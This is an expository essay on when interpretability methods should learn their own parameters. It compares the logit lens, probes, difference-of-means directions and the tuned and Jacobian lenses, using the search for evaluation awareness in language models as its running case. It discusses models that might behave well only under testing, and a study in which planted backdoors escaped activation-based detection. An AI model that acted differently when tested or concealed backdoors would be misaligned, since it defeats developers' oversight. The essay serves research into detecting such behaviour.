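# When an interpretability method should be allowed to learn parameters of its own

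## What interpretability methods learn, and the two errors that can follow

Interpretability is the study of what information a neural network's internal numbers carry and what the network computes from them. Some interpretability methods only read or average those numbers. Others train a part of their own, which may be as small as a linear classifier or as large as a second language model. This part has learned parameters, which are numbers the researcher fits by optimising an objective instead of taking them from the network.

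A trained part of an interpretability method can supply structure that the network lacks. The researcher then makes a false finding by reporting a property of the method as a property of the network. A parameter-free method, which optimises nothing of its own, avoids much of this danger, but it can miss structure that the network holds in a form the method cannot show.

The AI safety claim that "the model represents that it is being tested" is open to both errors. Developers test a model before release on the assumption that it will behave the same way in use. A model that recognised tests could behave well only while being tested, so several groups have looked for this recognition, which they call evaluation awareness, in models' internal numbers.

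### The numbers that the methods read

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. That length is the model's width. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, has a width of 4,096. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer consists of an attention module, which carries information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

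$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector and the two terms in the sum are what layer $k$ adds. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.)

An activation is the vector that a network computes at one layer and one position while it processes an input. An activation with 4,096 coordinates is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and many methods look for a direction in that space. An activation's score along a direction is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. The model computes such scores in its final step, where the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, contains one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Scoring the last activation along each of these directions gives one score per token, and the model uses these scores to pick the next token.

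### What each method fits

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) points out that several popular methods have the same form. They multiply an activation by a matrix, sometimes apply a simple non-linear function, and attach a meaning to each resulting number. They differ in where the matrix comes from.

The logit lens applies the model's own unembedding matrix to an activation from a middle layer, so it fits no new parameters. A researcher interested in evaluation awareness would use it to check whether tokens such as "test" or "exam" score highly at that layer.

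Other methods compute averages. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) takes the mean activation over prompts that present a test, subtracts the mean over prompts that present ordinary use, and treats the difference as the "testing" direction. Researchers often call such a direction a linear probe, although they compute it without an optimiser. The Jacobian lens averages how a small change to a middle-layer activation affects the final activation.

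A probe in the stricter sense is a classifier or regressor that the researcher trains on activations to predict a labelled property, here "test" or "not a test". The tuned lens needs no labels. For each layer, it learns an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) that brings the lens's scores close to the model's final output. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions and is trained to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few of them. For an alignment, the researcher writes down a small hypothetical mechanism, say one with a switch for "this is a test", then trains a map that locates the switch in the activations, so that swapping that part of the activations between two runs changes the output as the mechanism predicts. An activation verbalizer is a whole language model trained to take an activation as input and describe it in words.

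| What the method fits | Example | Learned parameters at width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Logit lens | 0 |
| Averages from the network | Difference of means; Jacobian lens | 0 (but 4,096 and about 16.8 million averaged numbers) |
| A classifier, to labels | Two-class linear probe | 4,097 |
| A map, to the model's outputs | Tuned lens, one layer | 16,781,312 |
| A dictionary, to activations | SAE with 65,536 features | about 537 million |
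| An alignment, to interventions | One square matrix | about 16.8 million, and more if the map is non-linear |
| A language model, to descriptions | Activation verbalizer | billions |

A two-class linear probe has one weight per coordinate and one constant. An affine map has 4,096 × 4,096 weights and 4,096 constants. An SAE has an encoder and a decoder, each with 4,096 × 65,536 weights, plus constants. Researchers usually start a verbalizer from a copy of the model under study, so it is as large as that model, even if training updates only some of its weights.

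These counts are a rough guide to how much a method could add, but the training target matters too. An SAE is trained without the "test" labels that a probe receives with every training example, so its 537 million parameters cannot simply memorise which prompts were tests. But someone has to look through the SAE's 65,536 features afterwards and decide that one of them means "test", and that person can be wrong. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the technique, notes that a probe's measured performance depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the network. An accuracy figure alone does not separate those contributions.

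### Why fitting is risky

The basic argument comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They observed that if an activation preserves all the information in the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. Suppose that no two prompts $x$ produce the same activation $h$. Then some function $g$ recovers the prompt from the activation, $x = g(h)$. Any labelling of prompts $y = f(x)$ can therefore be written as $y = f(g(h))$, so a function from activations to labels exists for every property of the text. This is as true of "this prompt is a test" as of "the third word has an even number of letters". A probe flexible enough to approximate $f(g(h))$ will do well on both, so its success doesn't show whether the network or the probe worked out the property. As a remedy, Hewitt and Liang introduced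 control tasks, which use random labels that a probe can match only by memorising them.

In 2019 the premise was an assumption. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved it for standard transformer language models. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their final activations at the last token is a real-analytic function of the network's weights. Real-analyticity is a strong form of smoothness, and a real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw hits with probability zero. The proof gives one choice of weights for which the distance is positive, so the function is not zero everywhere. It then shows that gradient descent does not push the weights into the measure-zero set. So different prompts get different activations with probability one, at random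 initialisation and after any finite number of training steps.

The theorem allows collisions if a model gives two tokens identical starting vectors, rounds numbers coarsely, or uses non-smooth components. But Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no collision, so the premise seems to hold in practice.

The argument does not show that the function from activations to labels is simple. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes this distinction for prompt recovery, where the activations determine a single correct answer but computing it is difficult. A linear probe with 4,097 parameters cannot express most labellings of a large set of prompts. The danger Hewitt and Liang describe therefore grows with the size of the probe and the amount of data.

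A small probe can still produce a false finding in another way, as Devbunova showed in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026). Devbunova trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat requests of matched length. When another model rewrote the ordinary requests in a benchmark layout, such as multiple-choice questions, the probe classified 94.5% of them as "evaluation". It classified none of the test items in conversational form that way. Rewriting requests in an academic tone, without the layout, had almost no effect. The network does distinguish benchmark layout from chat, but the probe's finding was called "evaluation" only because the training labels used that word. When Devbunova retrained the probe on data in which both classes contained both layouts, the error on rewritten requests fell to 7.2%. However, all the ordinary requests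 still came from one collection of chats, so the second probe may partly have learned to recognise the collection.

Averaging instead of fitting does not remove the problem, so having trained nothing is a weak defence. A difference of means is in effect a very rigid classifier, and the researcher still chooses the prompts. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built 36 "testing" directions by wrapping identical task text in different announcements of a test or of ordinary use. Three of the wordings differed only in how they announced ordinary use, yet across four models of one family, the correlation between model size and evaluation-awareness score ranged from +0.94 to −0.82 depending on the wording. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores.

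### Why refusing to fit is risky

The best argument for letting an interpretability method learn parameters is that two models can give identical output scores on every input and still have different internal vectors. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions, the final activations of two such models are related by an invertible affine map, $h' = Mh + b$, and the models' behaviour gives no reason to prefer either set of activations. A fixed reading, such as "coordinate 1,207 is high when the prompt is a test", may therefore work on the first model and fail on the second, although both contain the same information. A linear probe refitted on the second model recovers exactly the scores it gave on the first, because an affine change of coordinates turns every linear probe into another linear probe.

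The theorem concerns the last layer, where the logit lens is safe because the unembedding matrix changes together with the activations. The lens can fail at earlier layers. Barez and colleagues point out that applying the unembedding matrix to a middle layer assumes the activation is already in the format the output step expects, and it may not be. If "test" and "exam" score low at layer 15, the network may still separate tests from ordinary use along a direction that the unembedding matrix does not map to words like these.

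Fitted methods also miss structure when the researcher trains them to predict the wrong thing. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case, a small transformer that other researchers trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to classify the piece on a square as black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, which suggested that the network did not store the board in a linear form. Probes trained to classify the piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The survey also lists concepts that do not lie along a line. Some language models place the days of the week on a circle, so a score along any single direction gives nearly the same value to days on opposite sides of it. A slightly richer probe helps in such cases. On a task that required comparing two tokens,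 Lee and Kondor's quadratic probe beat a linear one by 16.8 to 20 percentage points of AUROC, a measure of how well a score ranks one class above the other, on which chance is 50%.

### Five claims inside one sentence

How much a trained part matters depends on what the researcher wants to conclude, which published papers often leave unclear. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. "The model represents that it is being tested" could mean that the information is present in the activations, that a simple function can read it, that training put it there, that the model uses it, or that a description of it in words is true. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the next. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026)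 sorts claims about features into six levels and likewise treats the levels as different commitments rather than a chain of implications.

Nikolaou and colleagues show that the final activation at the last token almost surely determines the whole prompt, so it contains whatever the prompt settles. This does not extend to facts the prompt leaves open. For example, the same exam question can come from a benchmark or from a student. If the text is identical, the activations are too, so the model can at most represent that the text looks like a test.

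Whether a simple function can read the information is an empirical question. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built a difference-of-means direction from 16 pairs of prompts, one announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and used it to separate real chats from items in an honesty benchmark. At the best layer, it reached an AUROC above 0.7 in every model, and random directions did not reproduce the result. Because the direction came from explicit announcements, it was less likely to reflect benchmark layout than Devbunova's first probe. However, the chats and the benchmark items still differ in layout and topic, and on a different test set Noël found that a direction carrying no information about evaluation recovered a substantial part of the published scores. The AUROC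 is therefore stronger evidence that a linear function separates these two sets than it is for any claim about tests.

Showing that training put the information there requires a comparison with a network that lacks that training. Heidari and colleagues had several checkpoints of the Olmo models. The separation already existed in the base models, before any training as assistants, so assistant training did not create it, although it grew stronger with the first round of that training. Testing whether pretraining created the separation would require an untrained network with random weights, because the base checkpoints have already been pretrained.

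The claim that a model uses information about a property is stronger than the claim that its activations carry that information. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding's criteria, discussed in *Representation in large language models* (2025), require both: the activations must carry information about the property, and the system must use that information to perform its task. The usual evidence for use is an intervention, which changes an activation during a run to test whether the output changes as predicted. When Heidari and colleagues added their direction to the residual stream of four of the models, the models talked more about being under evaluation, by between 0.2 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. This shows that the direction can influence the output, but not that the models normally rely on it. Without the intervention, the direction's score on a prompt had almost no relation to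 what the model then said about being tested, with rank correlations below 0.19 for every model and layer. That null result is weak evidence, because at least 93.9% of each model's responses scored zero, which left little variation to measure.

A description of an activation can be false even when the activation can be rebuilt from it. Natural language autoencoders train a verbalizer to describe an activation in words and a second model to rebuild the activation from the description. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a successful rebuild shows only that the text carries enough information to pick out the activation. For example, a verbalizer might write "the model suspects an exam" whenever the prompt has a multiple-choice layout. The second model can learn what that phrase stands for and rebuild the activation well, even if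 the model being described suspects nothing. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that under the standard training recipe the descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also contained more and more unsupported details.

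## Starting with methods that train nothing, and what they miss

A researcher who wants to know whether a model represents that it is being tested should begin with a method that fits no parameters, because then no optimiser has searched for a way to produce the answer. If such a method ranks "exam" among the top tokens at a middle layer while the model processes an unannounced test, a probe that memorised its labels cannot be the explanation. Such a method also needs no labelled data or training run. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites studies in which the logit lens, or a trained version of it, recovered facts that the model had been told to keep secret.

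Even when a method trains nothing, the researcher still chooses a layer, a token position, the prompts to compare and the words that count as a hit. Each choice assumes something about where and how the network represents the property. A wrong choice can make the method miss the property, and a search over many layers and words can turn up a hit by chance.

### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to an activation $h_\ell$ from a middle layer, after the same rescaling that the model gives its last activation:

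$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\,W_U.$$

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, compare this with the model's real output, which is

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k>\ell} F_k\Big)\,W_U,$$

where $F_k$ is whatever layer $k$ adds to the residual stream. The logit lens sets that sum to zero. It therefore gives the prediction the model would make if all the remaining layers added nothing.

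The format mismatch that Barez and colleagues warn about can arise because only the last layers have to match $W_U$. An earlier layer can store a concept along whatever direction suits the next computation, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out.

The method dates from 2020 and worked reasonably well on GPT-2. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues listed several models on which it did not. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no sensible predictions before layer 21 of 32. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token.

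They also found that the lens is biased towards certain tokens. At each layer of GPT-Neo-2.7B, they averaged the lens's token probabilities over a large body of text and compared this average with that of the model's real output. The two differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, while the same measure gave 0.0068 bits between the outputs of two Pythia models, one 75 times the size of the other. A bias that large could make "exam" rank high at layer 15 on every input, so a researcher should check its rank on ordinary prompts before counting it as a hit.

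Those models came out in 2021 and 2022, but the mismatch between layers persists. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), the mechanism that completes a phrase with "worst" looks like noise under the logit lens until layer 9, while a trained lens makes it legible from layer 3. The logit lens is also limited to single tokens, and *PatchLens* (2026) warns that information the model relies on later may never appear as a top-ranked token.

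### The difference between two means

The difference of means does not depend on the output vocabulary. With $\mu^+$ for the mean activation over inputs that have the property and $\mu^-$ for the mean over inputs that lack it, the direction is

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-.$$

This is the most common way to build a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026) calls this method a strong baseline, based on the AxBench benchmark.

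Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain why it can find a better direction than a trained classifier. A made-up case with two coordinates shows the argument. Let

$$h = t\,(1,0) + f\,(1,1),$$

where $t$ is $+1$ for true statements and $-1$ for false ones, and $f$ is an unrelated feature spread evenly between $-3$ and $3$ in both sets. The $f$ terms average out, so the difference of means is $(2,0)$, which is the direction along which the network stores truth. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, heads for $(1,-1)$ instead, because $f$ cancels along that direction and the score is exactly $t$. The trained direction classifies every statement correctly, while the difference of means gets only two thirds right. But adding the trained direction to an activation changes $f$ as well as $t$. So the trained direction is better for sorting statements, and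 the difference of means is better for finding where the network stores truth.

Marks and Tegmark compared difference-of-means and logistic-regression directions in LLaMA-2 models. They computed both from statements about which country a city is in, then added each to the model's activations on false statements about Spanish vocabulary. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference of means moved the output 77% of the way towards treating the false statements as true, against 13% for logistic regression. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 58% and 55%, so the advantage may not carry over to larger models.

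Whether a difference of means or a trained direction works better also depends on the property, and on whether the goal is detection or steering. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared the two on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, testing detection on data unlike the training data. Logistic regression was slightly better at detecting deception (AUROC 0.72 against 0.70) and high-stakes conversations (0.77 against 0.74), while the difference of means steered better. For sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim), a difference of means detected best, at 0.88, and a trained direction steered best. That difference of means used only the last token. The sycophantic and candid replies shared a template and differed mainly in their final word, so averaging over all the tokens diluted the signal.

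The difference between two sets' means can also miss a distinction because of how the data are distributed. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that a trained classifier can separate the sets better when the difference between their means is not the best separating direction. If the means are equal, their difference is zero, however much the sets differ in other ways. Logistic regression then returns a zero direction too, and only a non-linear probe could tell the sets apart.

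The method can also produce false findings without any training, as the previous section showed for "testing" directions. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) gives a clear example. The task was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it, and the direction came from comparing a model's successes with its failures on contradictions. Nearly every success was an answer of "contradiction" and nearly every failure an answer of "entailment", so the direction captured a preference for one label over the other. It would have looked the same in a model that understood nothing about contradiction. Differences in topic, writing style and length can affect a direction in the same way, and *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) adds that some imbalance can remain even after a researcher has balanced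 the two sets of examples.

### Masking one word and then another

Sometimes the property is a relation between words, and no single direction would express it. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, wanted to know whether BERT, a model trained to fill in hidden words, had picked up grammar. To measure how much word $x_j$ matters to word $x_i$, they hid $x_i$ and recorded the vector BERT computed at its position. Then they hid $x_j$ as well and recorded the vector again. The impact of $x_j$ on $x_i$ is the distance between the two:

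$$f(x_i, x_j) = d\big(H(x \setminus \{x_i\})_i,\; H(x \setminus \{x_i, x_j\})_i\big).$$

Here $H(\cdot)_i$ is the vector at position $i$, and the backslash marks the hidden words. Repeating this for every pair of words gives a table of impacts for the sentence. A standard parsing algorithm turns the table into a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on grammatically. Wu and colleagues then calculated the percentage of words with the correct link.

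| Method | Short newspaper sentences | PUD, a second set of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between vectors, Eisner's algorithm | 58.6 | 41.7 |
| Change in the word's probability, Eisner's algorithm | 52.7 | 34.1 |
| Distance between vectors, Chu-Liu/Edmonds algorithm | 51.5 | 33.2 |
| Link every word to the next word | 49.5 | 35.0 |
| BERT with random weights | 16.9 | 10.2 |

The gap between BERT and its random-weight version is large, so most of the recovered structure depends on training. The comparison with the crude next-word rule is much closer, and it depends on choices unrelated to BERT. On PUD, two of the three variants do worse than the rule. Eisner's algorithm does best partly because it forbids crossing links, which suits English, so a method with no learned parameters can still add grammatical structure that didn't come from BERT.

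Wu and colleagues also applied the method to whole documents, hiding one clause at a time to recover how the clauses depend on one another. The best variant got 34.4% of the links right, against 41.5% for a rule that links each clause to the one before. Wu and colleagues describe their scores as a lower bound on how much structure BERT captures, because the method isn't trained to follow human annotators' conventions. In "It closed on Sunday", for example, the method treats "on" as the head of the phrase "on Sunday", while the annotators chose "Sunday". Linguists have used both conventions. A probe trained on annotated trees would learn the annotators' choice and score higher, but some of the improvement would come from the probe.

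### Subtracting the model before fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. An auditor who has both versions of a model can compare their activations to find out what the new data taught it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, call their version of this the Activation Difference Lens. They ran both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and took the middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. At each position $j$ they averaged the difference over the samples:

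$$\bar\delta_j = \mathrm{mean}\big(h^{\text{fine-tuned}}_j - h^{\text{base}}_j\big).$$

They applied the logit lens to these averages. They also used Patchscope, which inserts the vector into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a token, so that the model's next token serves as a label for the vector. Finally, they added the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated requests.

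One of their models had been fine-tuned only on number sequences, which gave it a preference for cats. Patchscope returned "cat" and "kitty", and when they asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it included a cat. Across 33 fine-tuned models, they gave the readings to an agent built on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to each pair of models. The agent identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases, and in 82% when it had the readings but no prompts. An agent with 50 prompts but no readings identified it in 39%.

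These are strong positive results from a method with no learned parameters, though it has settings. A language model chose how strongly to scale the vector in Patchscope, and another set the steering strength by searching for the largest value that kept the text coherent.

These methods also clearly miss some changes. The 33 models had each learned one narrow thing. When Minder and colleagues mixed the fine-tuning text with an equal amount of ordinary text, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the general topic. Yet the added text did fairly little to stop two of the three models they tested from learning the false facts in the fine-tuning data. Ordinary chat training, which changes how a model responds to almost any request, left little or no trace.

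Another method that trains nothing recovers some of what the Activation Difference Lens misses. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the two models' output scores on ordinary text, rather than their activations, and counts which tokens the fine-tuning raised most often. It found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture tested, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning text. So the information was available on the same kind of text, but the averaged middle-layer difference didn't show it.

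Both comparisons work only if fine-tuning leaves some trace on ordinary text. Petrowitsch and colleagues planted backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger, and penalised the model during training for departing from the original on prompts without the trigger. Comparing activations or outputs then failed to reveal the backdoors, although comparing the two models' weights mostly still worked. They also trained control models on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. Two apparent detections also showed up in the controls, so they reflected the fine-tuning prompts and not the backdoor.

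### Vectors that steer a model but cannot be decoded

A direction can have a large effect on a model's output even when the logit lens yields nothing interpretable from it. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied function vectors, which are differences between mean activations that capture a task. For the task of naming a country's capital, the vector is the mean activation on prompts with worked examples minus the mean on prompts without them. Adding it to the residual stream can make the model do the task with no examples in the prompt.

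Nadaf tried 12 tasks on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, for 72 combinations in total. Steering counted as successful if accuracy was above 10%. The logit lens counted as successful if, at its best layer, the right token was among the top ten on more than 10% of the unsteered prompts. Both methods succeeded in 58 combinations, only the lens in 3, only steering in 10, and neither in 1. The lens passed this low bar in 61 of the 72, a better record than it had on GPT-Neo, but some of its failures were large. On the base Llama model, steering at layer 4 produced the right capital 88% of the time, while the lens never got above 5.6%.

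To test whether a format mismatch explained the failures, Nadaf trained a light version of the tuned lens, with one scaling factor and one offset per coordinate. Of the 14 gaps counted in this check (the main table has 10), 13 remained. The light lens can stretch and shift coordinates but cannot mix them, so it would not correct a middle layer that stores the answer along a rotated direction. The result therefore doesn't quite rule out a format mismatch, although Nadaf takes it to. A small non-linear probe did better than its control task in 5 of the 10 main cases, so in those cases the untrained lens had missed information that a trained method could recover. Nothing Nadaf tried recovered the answer in the other five.

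Some of the gap probably comes from the scoring. Steering succeeded if the answer appeared anywhere in the next few tokens, whereas the lens had to show the answer's first token immediately. Even on steered runs, the lens's best score for capitals on the base Llama model was 7.8%. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's own next-token scores. If the 7.8% covers that layer, as the unsteered reading did, the model was naming the capital a token or two after the position where the lens was scored.

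A second result does not depend on when the answer appears. Nadaf applied the lens to the function vectors and looked at the top 50 tokens. On average, between 0.3% and 3.5% of them were correct answers to the task, and the tokens were incoherent even for vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy. Nadaf argues that the vector never holds the answer, only an instruction, such as "give the capital", that later layers carry out. This fits the finding that the vectors work best at early layers, while answers become readable only at late ones. A model could likewise have a direction that makes it behave as it does in tests, without "test" or "exam" ever ranking high in the lens.

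### When a null result justifies fitting something

A null result from a parameter-free method supports only the conclusion that the property does not appear, at the layers and positions examined, in the form the method reads. For the logit lens, this means that the activation does not produce high scores for the tokens the researcher had in mind. The network may still have the property, so an auditor should not clear a model on the basis of a null result.

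A null result deserves more weight if the method detects the property in the same model when the property is known to be there. For evaluation awareness, prompts that openly announce a test provide this check. If "test" and "exam" do not rise at the end of such a prompt, their absence on an unannounced test is uninformative. If they do rise, their absence on an unannounced test is some evidence that the model is not representing that test in the same way, though it could still be representing it in another.

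After a null result, the next step should usually be another method that trains nothing, since Kocher and colleagues used output scores to recover what the activation difference had missed. The researcher can also change the layer, the token position or the distance measure with little effort, provided they report how many versions they tried.

Fitting parameters is justified when a method that trains nothing fails the check on announced tests, or when there is separate evidence that the network has the information. For example, the model might behave differently in tests and in ordinary use, or adding a direction might change its output. The researcher should then fit the smallest part that would fix the likely cause of the miss. This is an affine map to the final layer if the middle layers use a different format, a linear classifier if the two sets overlap along the difference of their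 means, or a non-linear classifier if the means coincide.

Some questions need no fitting. A researcher who only wants to know whether the model is about to output the word "test" can read the model's output scores. Without a failed check or separate evidence, a null result is a poor reason to try larger and larger probes until one succeeds, because, as Hewitt and Liang argue, a large enough probe with enough data will eventually find any property that the prompt determines.

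## Training a lens: how the training target changes the reading

When the logit lens fails because a middle layer uses a different format from the last one, the simplest remedy is a matrix that converts one format into the other. Researchers can train this matrix to make the lens reproduce the model's final output, or they can measure how small changes at the middle layer affect later activations and average the measurements. Both methods produce a matrix of the same size, but they can give different readings of the same activation. For example, only one of them might indicate that a model represents "test" at layer 15.

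### Two ways to obtain the matrix

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$ for each layer and then applies the logit lens:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The constant stands in for the average of what the remaining layers add, which the logit lens sets to zero. The matrix corrects for changes of format between layers. Training chooses both to minimise

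$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p \,\|\, \mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)\big)\big],$$

where $p$ is the model's own final distribution over the next token and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the KL divergence, measures how far the lens's distribution is from it. The optimiser starts from the identity matrix and takes 250 steps. A full set of lenses takes less than an hour on one eight-GPU machine.

Belrose and colleagues argue that this target avoids a problem with ordinary probes. Hewitt and Liang showed that a probe trained on outside labels can learn to compute the labels itself. The tuned lens's target comes from the model, so training does not reward the lens for learning facts that the model lacks. But the target comes from the end of the model, so training does reward the lens for computing at layer 15 something that the model computes only at layer 30.

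The Jacobian lens dates from July 2026. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed it at the AI company Anthropic. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, in which each entry gives the rate at which one coordinate of a later activation changes when one coordinate of the current activation changes. The lens uses an average of such matrices:

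$$J_\ell = \operatorname{mean}_{\,s\le u}\left(\frac{\partial h_{L,u}}{\partial h_{\ell,s}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{JacobianLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(J_\ell h_\ell).$$

Here $L$ is the last layer, $s$ is the position of the current activation, and $u$ runs over $s$ and every later position in the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, drawn from text similar to a model's pretraining data. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the result is the logit lens.

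The Jacobian lens depends on data, since other prompts would give a somewhat different matrix. But it has no learned parameters, because no step in the calculation compares the lens's reading with the model's output and then corrects the matrix.

The calculation takes one backward pass per coordinate and prompt, or about four million passes for 1,000 prompts at a width of 4,096. Far fewer prompts may be enough. In tests by Gurnee and colleagues, a lens averaged over ten prompts beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens at finding the concepts they were looking for.

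### Mars and red in a toy example

Suppose that an activation has a single coordinate, $a$. It is 1 if the model has identified the planet in a question as Mars and 0 otherwise, and each value occurs half the time. The later layers keep $a$ and also use it to compute a second number, $b$, which stands for "red":

$$b = \frac{1}{1+e^{-20(a-1/2)}}.$$

This function is a steep step with flat ends, giving 0.00005 at $a=0$ and 0.99995 at $a=1$. The final state is the pair $(a,b)$, and a lens has to turn the single number $a$ into one score for "Mars" and another for "red".

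Least-squares regression fits the straight line that best predicts each final coordinate from $a$. The slope for "Mars" is 1. The slope for "red" is 0.9999, because $b$ rises by almost 1 when $a$ goes from 0 to 1. When the planet is Mars, the regression lens therefore gives "Mars" and "red" the same score, although the model has not yet computed the colour. The tuned lens minimises a KL divergence instead of a squared error, but its training rewards the same shortcut.

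The derivative of $a$ with respect to itself is 1. The derivative of $b$ with respect to $a$ is $20\,b(1-b)$, which is about 0.0009 at both values of $a$ because both values lie on the flat parts of the step. The average derivative is therefore 1 for "Mars" and about 0.0009 for "red", so the lens shows only "Mars".

| Lens | Score for "Mars" at $a=1$ | Score for "red" at $a=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Regression onto the final state | 1 | 1 |
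| Average derivative | 1 | 0.0009 |

The regression lens shows that the activation contains enough information to predict "red". A researcher would be wrong only to conclude from this that the model has already computed "red" at this layer.

The average derivative can also miss dependencies. In the example, changing $a$ from 0 to 1 would switch "red" on, so the final state depends on $a$, but a derivative measures only the effect of a tiny change. This omission becomes serious if the later layers use $a$ to compute $b$ and then discard $a$. The derivative lens then gives everything a score near zero, even though the activation contains "Mars" and "Mars" determines the answer.

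Averaging over prompts can also hide a concept's effect. If a concept raises a token's score by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, its average effect is zero. For example, recognising a test could make a model refuse some requests more often and others less often, and the average derivative might then show no link to refusal.

### Comparing the three lenses on Claude

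Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For one prompt, the model had to identify Mars to answer "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at later and later layers. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but it returned meaningless fragments until 58% of the way through the network. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% onwards, with "Mars" lower in the ranking at some layers. These results match the toy example, though the researchers chose the prompt to illustrate the difference between the lenses.

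They then assembled six sets of prompts: multi-step facts, associations, multilingual prompts, arithmetic with several operations, poetry and typos. Each prompt had a known intermediate concept that the model should compute, but that appeared neither in the prompt nor as the predicted output. They applied each lens at one token position and checked whether the concept was among the top $k$ tokens at any layer. They repeated this for many values of $k$ and combined the results into one score per lens, which is 1 if the lens always ranks the concept first.

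The Jacobian lens had the highest score on all six sets. It beat the logit lens slightly on multi-step facts and associations, and by a wide margin on the other four. The tuned lens did worse than both and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. In those two sets, the chosen position was a full stop or a line break, where the next token reveals little about the concept.

The test excluded every concept that the model was about to output, so a lens trained to predict the output was bound to do poorly. This exclusion is reasonable if the researcher is looking for unspoken concepts. When Gurnee and colleagues instead measured agreement with the model's own next-token distribution, the order reversed. The tuned lens was the best predictor at every depth. The Jacobian lens was the worst, and through most of the network it was further from the output than the uncorrected logit lens.

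Each lens also assigns every token a direction in the middle layer, so the researchers could test by intervention whether those directions matter to the model. On multi-step facts, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the other lenses' directions. Part of this difference follows from how the Jacobian lens is defined, because its directions are those along which a small change has a large average effect on a token's score.

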